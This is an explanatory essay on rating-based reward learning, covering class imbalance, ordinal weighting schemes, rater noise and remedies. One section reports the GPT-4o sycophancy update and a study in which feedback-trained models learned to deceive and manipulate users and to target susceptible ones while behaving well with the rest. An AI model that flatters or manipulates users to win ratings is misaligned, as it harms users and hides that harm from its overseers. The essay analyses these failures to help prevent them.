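Most early clips are bad, and most later ones may be good. White and colleagues warn that long training can make the rating classes very unbalanced and harm reward learning. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with ratings from Google's Gemini model. When "bad" ratings dominated, many training batches contained only one class, so the program couldn't set sensible class boundaries, and the reward model tended to predict the most common class for everything.

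Luu and colleagues included clips from every class in every batch and gave rarer classes more weight in the reward model's loss. This helps a reward model because it has to learn the differences between classes.

RbRL-KL already gives each class a fixed weight, whatever its size, but this can give a clip in a small class too much influence. If there is one "very bad" clip and 500 "good" ones, the "very bad" clip has a weight of 1 and each "good" clip has 0.25/500, or 0.0005. One person's judgement of the "very bad" clip then counts 2,000 times as much as a judgement of any "good" clip. This can easily happen with real raters, since some participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study put only one clip in certain classes.

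Weighting each class by its size would reduce the influence of a single clip, but early failures would then dominate the push on the policy long after it had stopped producing them. A more cautious design would exclude a class until it had a minimum number of recent clips.

### From an order to a set of weights

The labels "very bad", "bad" and "good" are in order, but they don't show how far apart the ratings are. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 imply that the step from "very bad" to "bad" is twice as large as the step from "bad" to "good". In Wu and colleagues' multi-task reward model, the first step is more than five times as large as the second.

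One response is to use only the order. GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization), which Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, published in February, does this with reward-model scores for language-model answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, eight in the experiments. The best gets a weight of +2, the worst gets -2, and the others are spaced evenly between them:

$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

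Here G is the number of answers and ρ<sub>i</sub> is the rank of answer i, with 1 for the best. GRPO instead subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. The two can disagree about which answers to discourage, as this example with four answers shows:

| Reward-model score | Weight in GRPO | Weight in GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | +1.73 | +2.00 |
| 0.3 | -0.53 | +0.67 |
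| 0.2 | -0.58 | -0.67 |
| 0.1 | -0.63 | -2.00 |

If the reward model exaggerated the score of 5.0, that score pushes all the other answers down under GRPO, while GOPO limits its effect. But if the best answer really is far better, GOPO loses that information.

Choi and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to write summaries and chat replies. GOPO reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half as many training steps. GPT-5 then compared pairs of answers from the two methods at the same stage of training. With the largest model, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of the summary comparisons. For chat, it won between 46% and 59%, with 5 of 24 settings below 50%.

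The gains are modest in quality and larger in speed. Some of the speed gain may come from larger updates rather than from ranking. Choi and colleagues calculate that, with eight answers, GOPO increases the average squared size of the random part of the update by a factor of about 1.7, and they connect larger updates with faster learning. A GRPO run with updates of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

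GOPO also doesn't solve the problem of how to space human ratings, because equal steps are still a choice. It discards the absolute level of the ratings too, so among eight clips of Walker falling over, the least bad fall would get +2. That is reasonable when the policy has just produced all eight clips and needs a direction for improvement. But the clips were rated to keep the policy away from falls in general, and these scores give it no reason to stay away.

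### When people reward the wrong thing

Perfectly consistent ratings can still favour the wrong behaviour. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

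The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. User ratings probably amplified the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

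Tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since added such tests to its release process and committed to letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

Research had already shown that this kind of feedback could produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so the manipulation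 could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users.

Williams and colleagues trained their models with KTO, which uses the labels directly in the policy loss, whereas OpenAI used its ratings as part of the reward. Either method can teach a policy to please people in harmful ways. If users reject frank answers, a direct loss pushes the policy away from them, and a reward model learns to give them low scores.

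With a reward model, a developer can at least test for the problem before training any policy, by giving the model a frank answer and a flattering one with the same factual content and checking which scores higher. With a direct loss, the developer can inspect the ratings beforehand but has to train the policy to see how it generalises from them. A separate reward signal helps only if somebody tests it for the right fault, however, as the GPT-4o episode shows.

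A policy trained on a reward model can learn new behaviour that the model overrates. Pushing a policy away from a fixed set of rated clips avoids this risk, though the risk returns if users give fresh feedback over repeated rounds. RbRL-KL uses both a reward model and the push, so testing the reward model wouldn't show what the policy was learning from the push.

### Remedies

Averaging grades from several raters can reduce random error. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports that one person's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 had a reliability of 0.571, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel's average grade reached 0.802 on a related measure. By the standard formula for averaging, about three raters would give an improvement of that size.

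Three raters may not be enough to make the push safe. If each independently mislabels 10% of excellent clips as "very bad", a majority will mislabel 2.8% of them. With 900 excellent clips and 10 that really are very bad, about 72% of the "very bad" class would still be mislabelled excellent clips, and the class's push would be only 0.14 instead of 3.

If a second person checked only the clips that the first person called "very bad", and the strongest push were applied only when both agreed, this example would need 100 extra viewings instead of 1,820. Both people would still wrongly call about 9 of the 900 excellent clips "very bad", and the push would be 1.11. A third check would leave about one error and bring the push to about 2.7. These figures assume that raters make mistakes independently. If they all misunderstand the task or enjoy flattery, adding raters will only make the wrong answer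 look more reliable.

Zhang and Esposito show how to correct for differences in strictness. Their reviewers scored some of the same batches, so the differences between those scores measure how much stricter one reviewer is than another. Strictness also varied with the type of fault, so adding the same amount to all of a strict reviewer's scores wouldn't fully correct them. The method assumes that each reviewer's standards stay constant. Showing raters some old clips among the new ones would test that assumption and identify labels that need replacing.

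A bounded loss can limit the damage from the errors that remain. Luu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with mean absolute error, which for a single clip is 2(1 - P), where P is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. This loss never exceeds 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2P, so a label has almost no effect on training when P is very low. This happens even when the label is correct, a weakness KTO shares.

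Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong, and found it ineffective. They suspect the share is too hard to estimate when there are several classes. Their noisy labels came from an AI model, so label smoothing may work differently on human errors.

Fewer classes would also make rating easier, but with only two the push can't be graded, and White and colleagues got better results with three to seven. Wu and colleagues suggest basing the number of classes on the smallest difference in behaviour that people can notice. Ratings could also be combined with comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to rank the paintings, and fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two ways of calculating scores from the comparisons differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale without those fixed points,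 and 0.16 with them.

Real ratings are good enough for some uses. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, R4 did only slightly worse with ratings from people than with simulated ones. But that result applies to learning a reward from the order of the ratings. The push also depends on the level of each rating and the spacing between classes, and no one has published a test of it with deliberately corrupted labels. Such a test could relabel a known share of top-rated clips as "very bad", first only for the push and then only for the reward model, and compare how much each change harms the policy.
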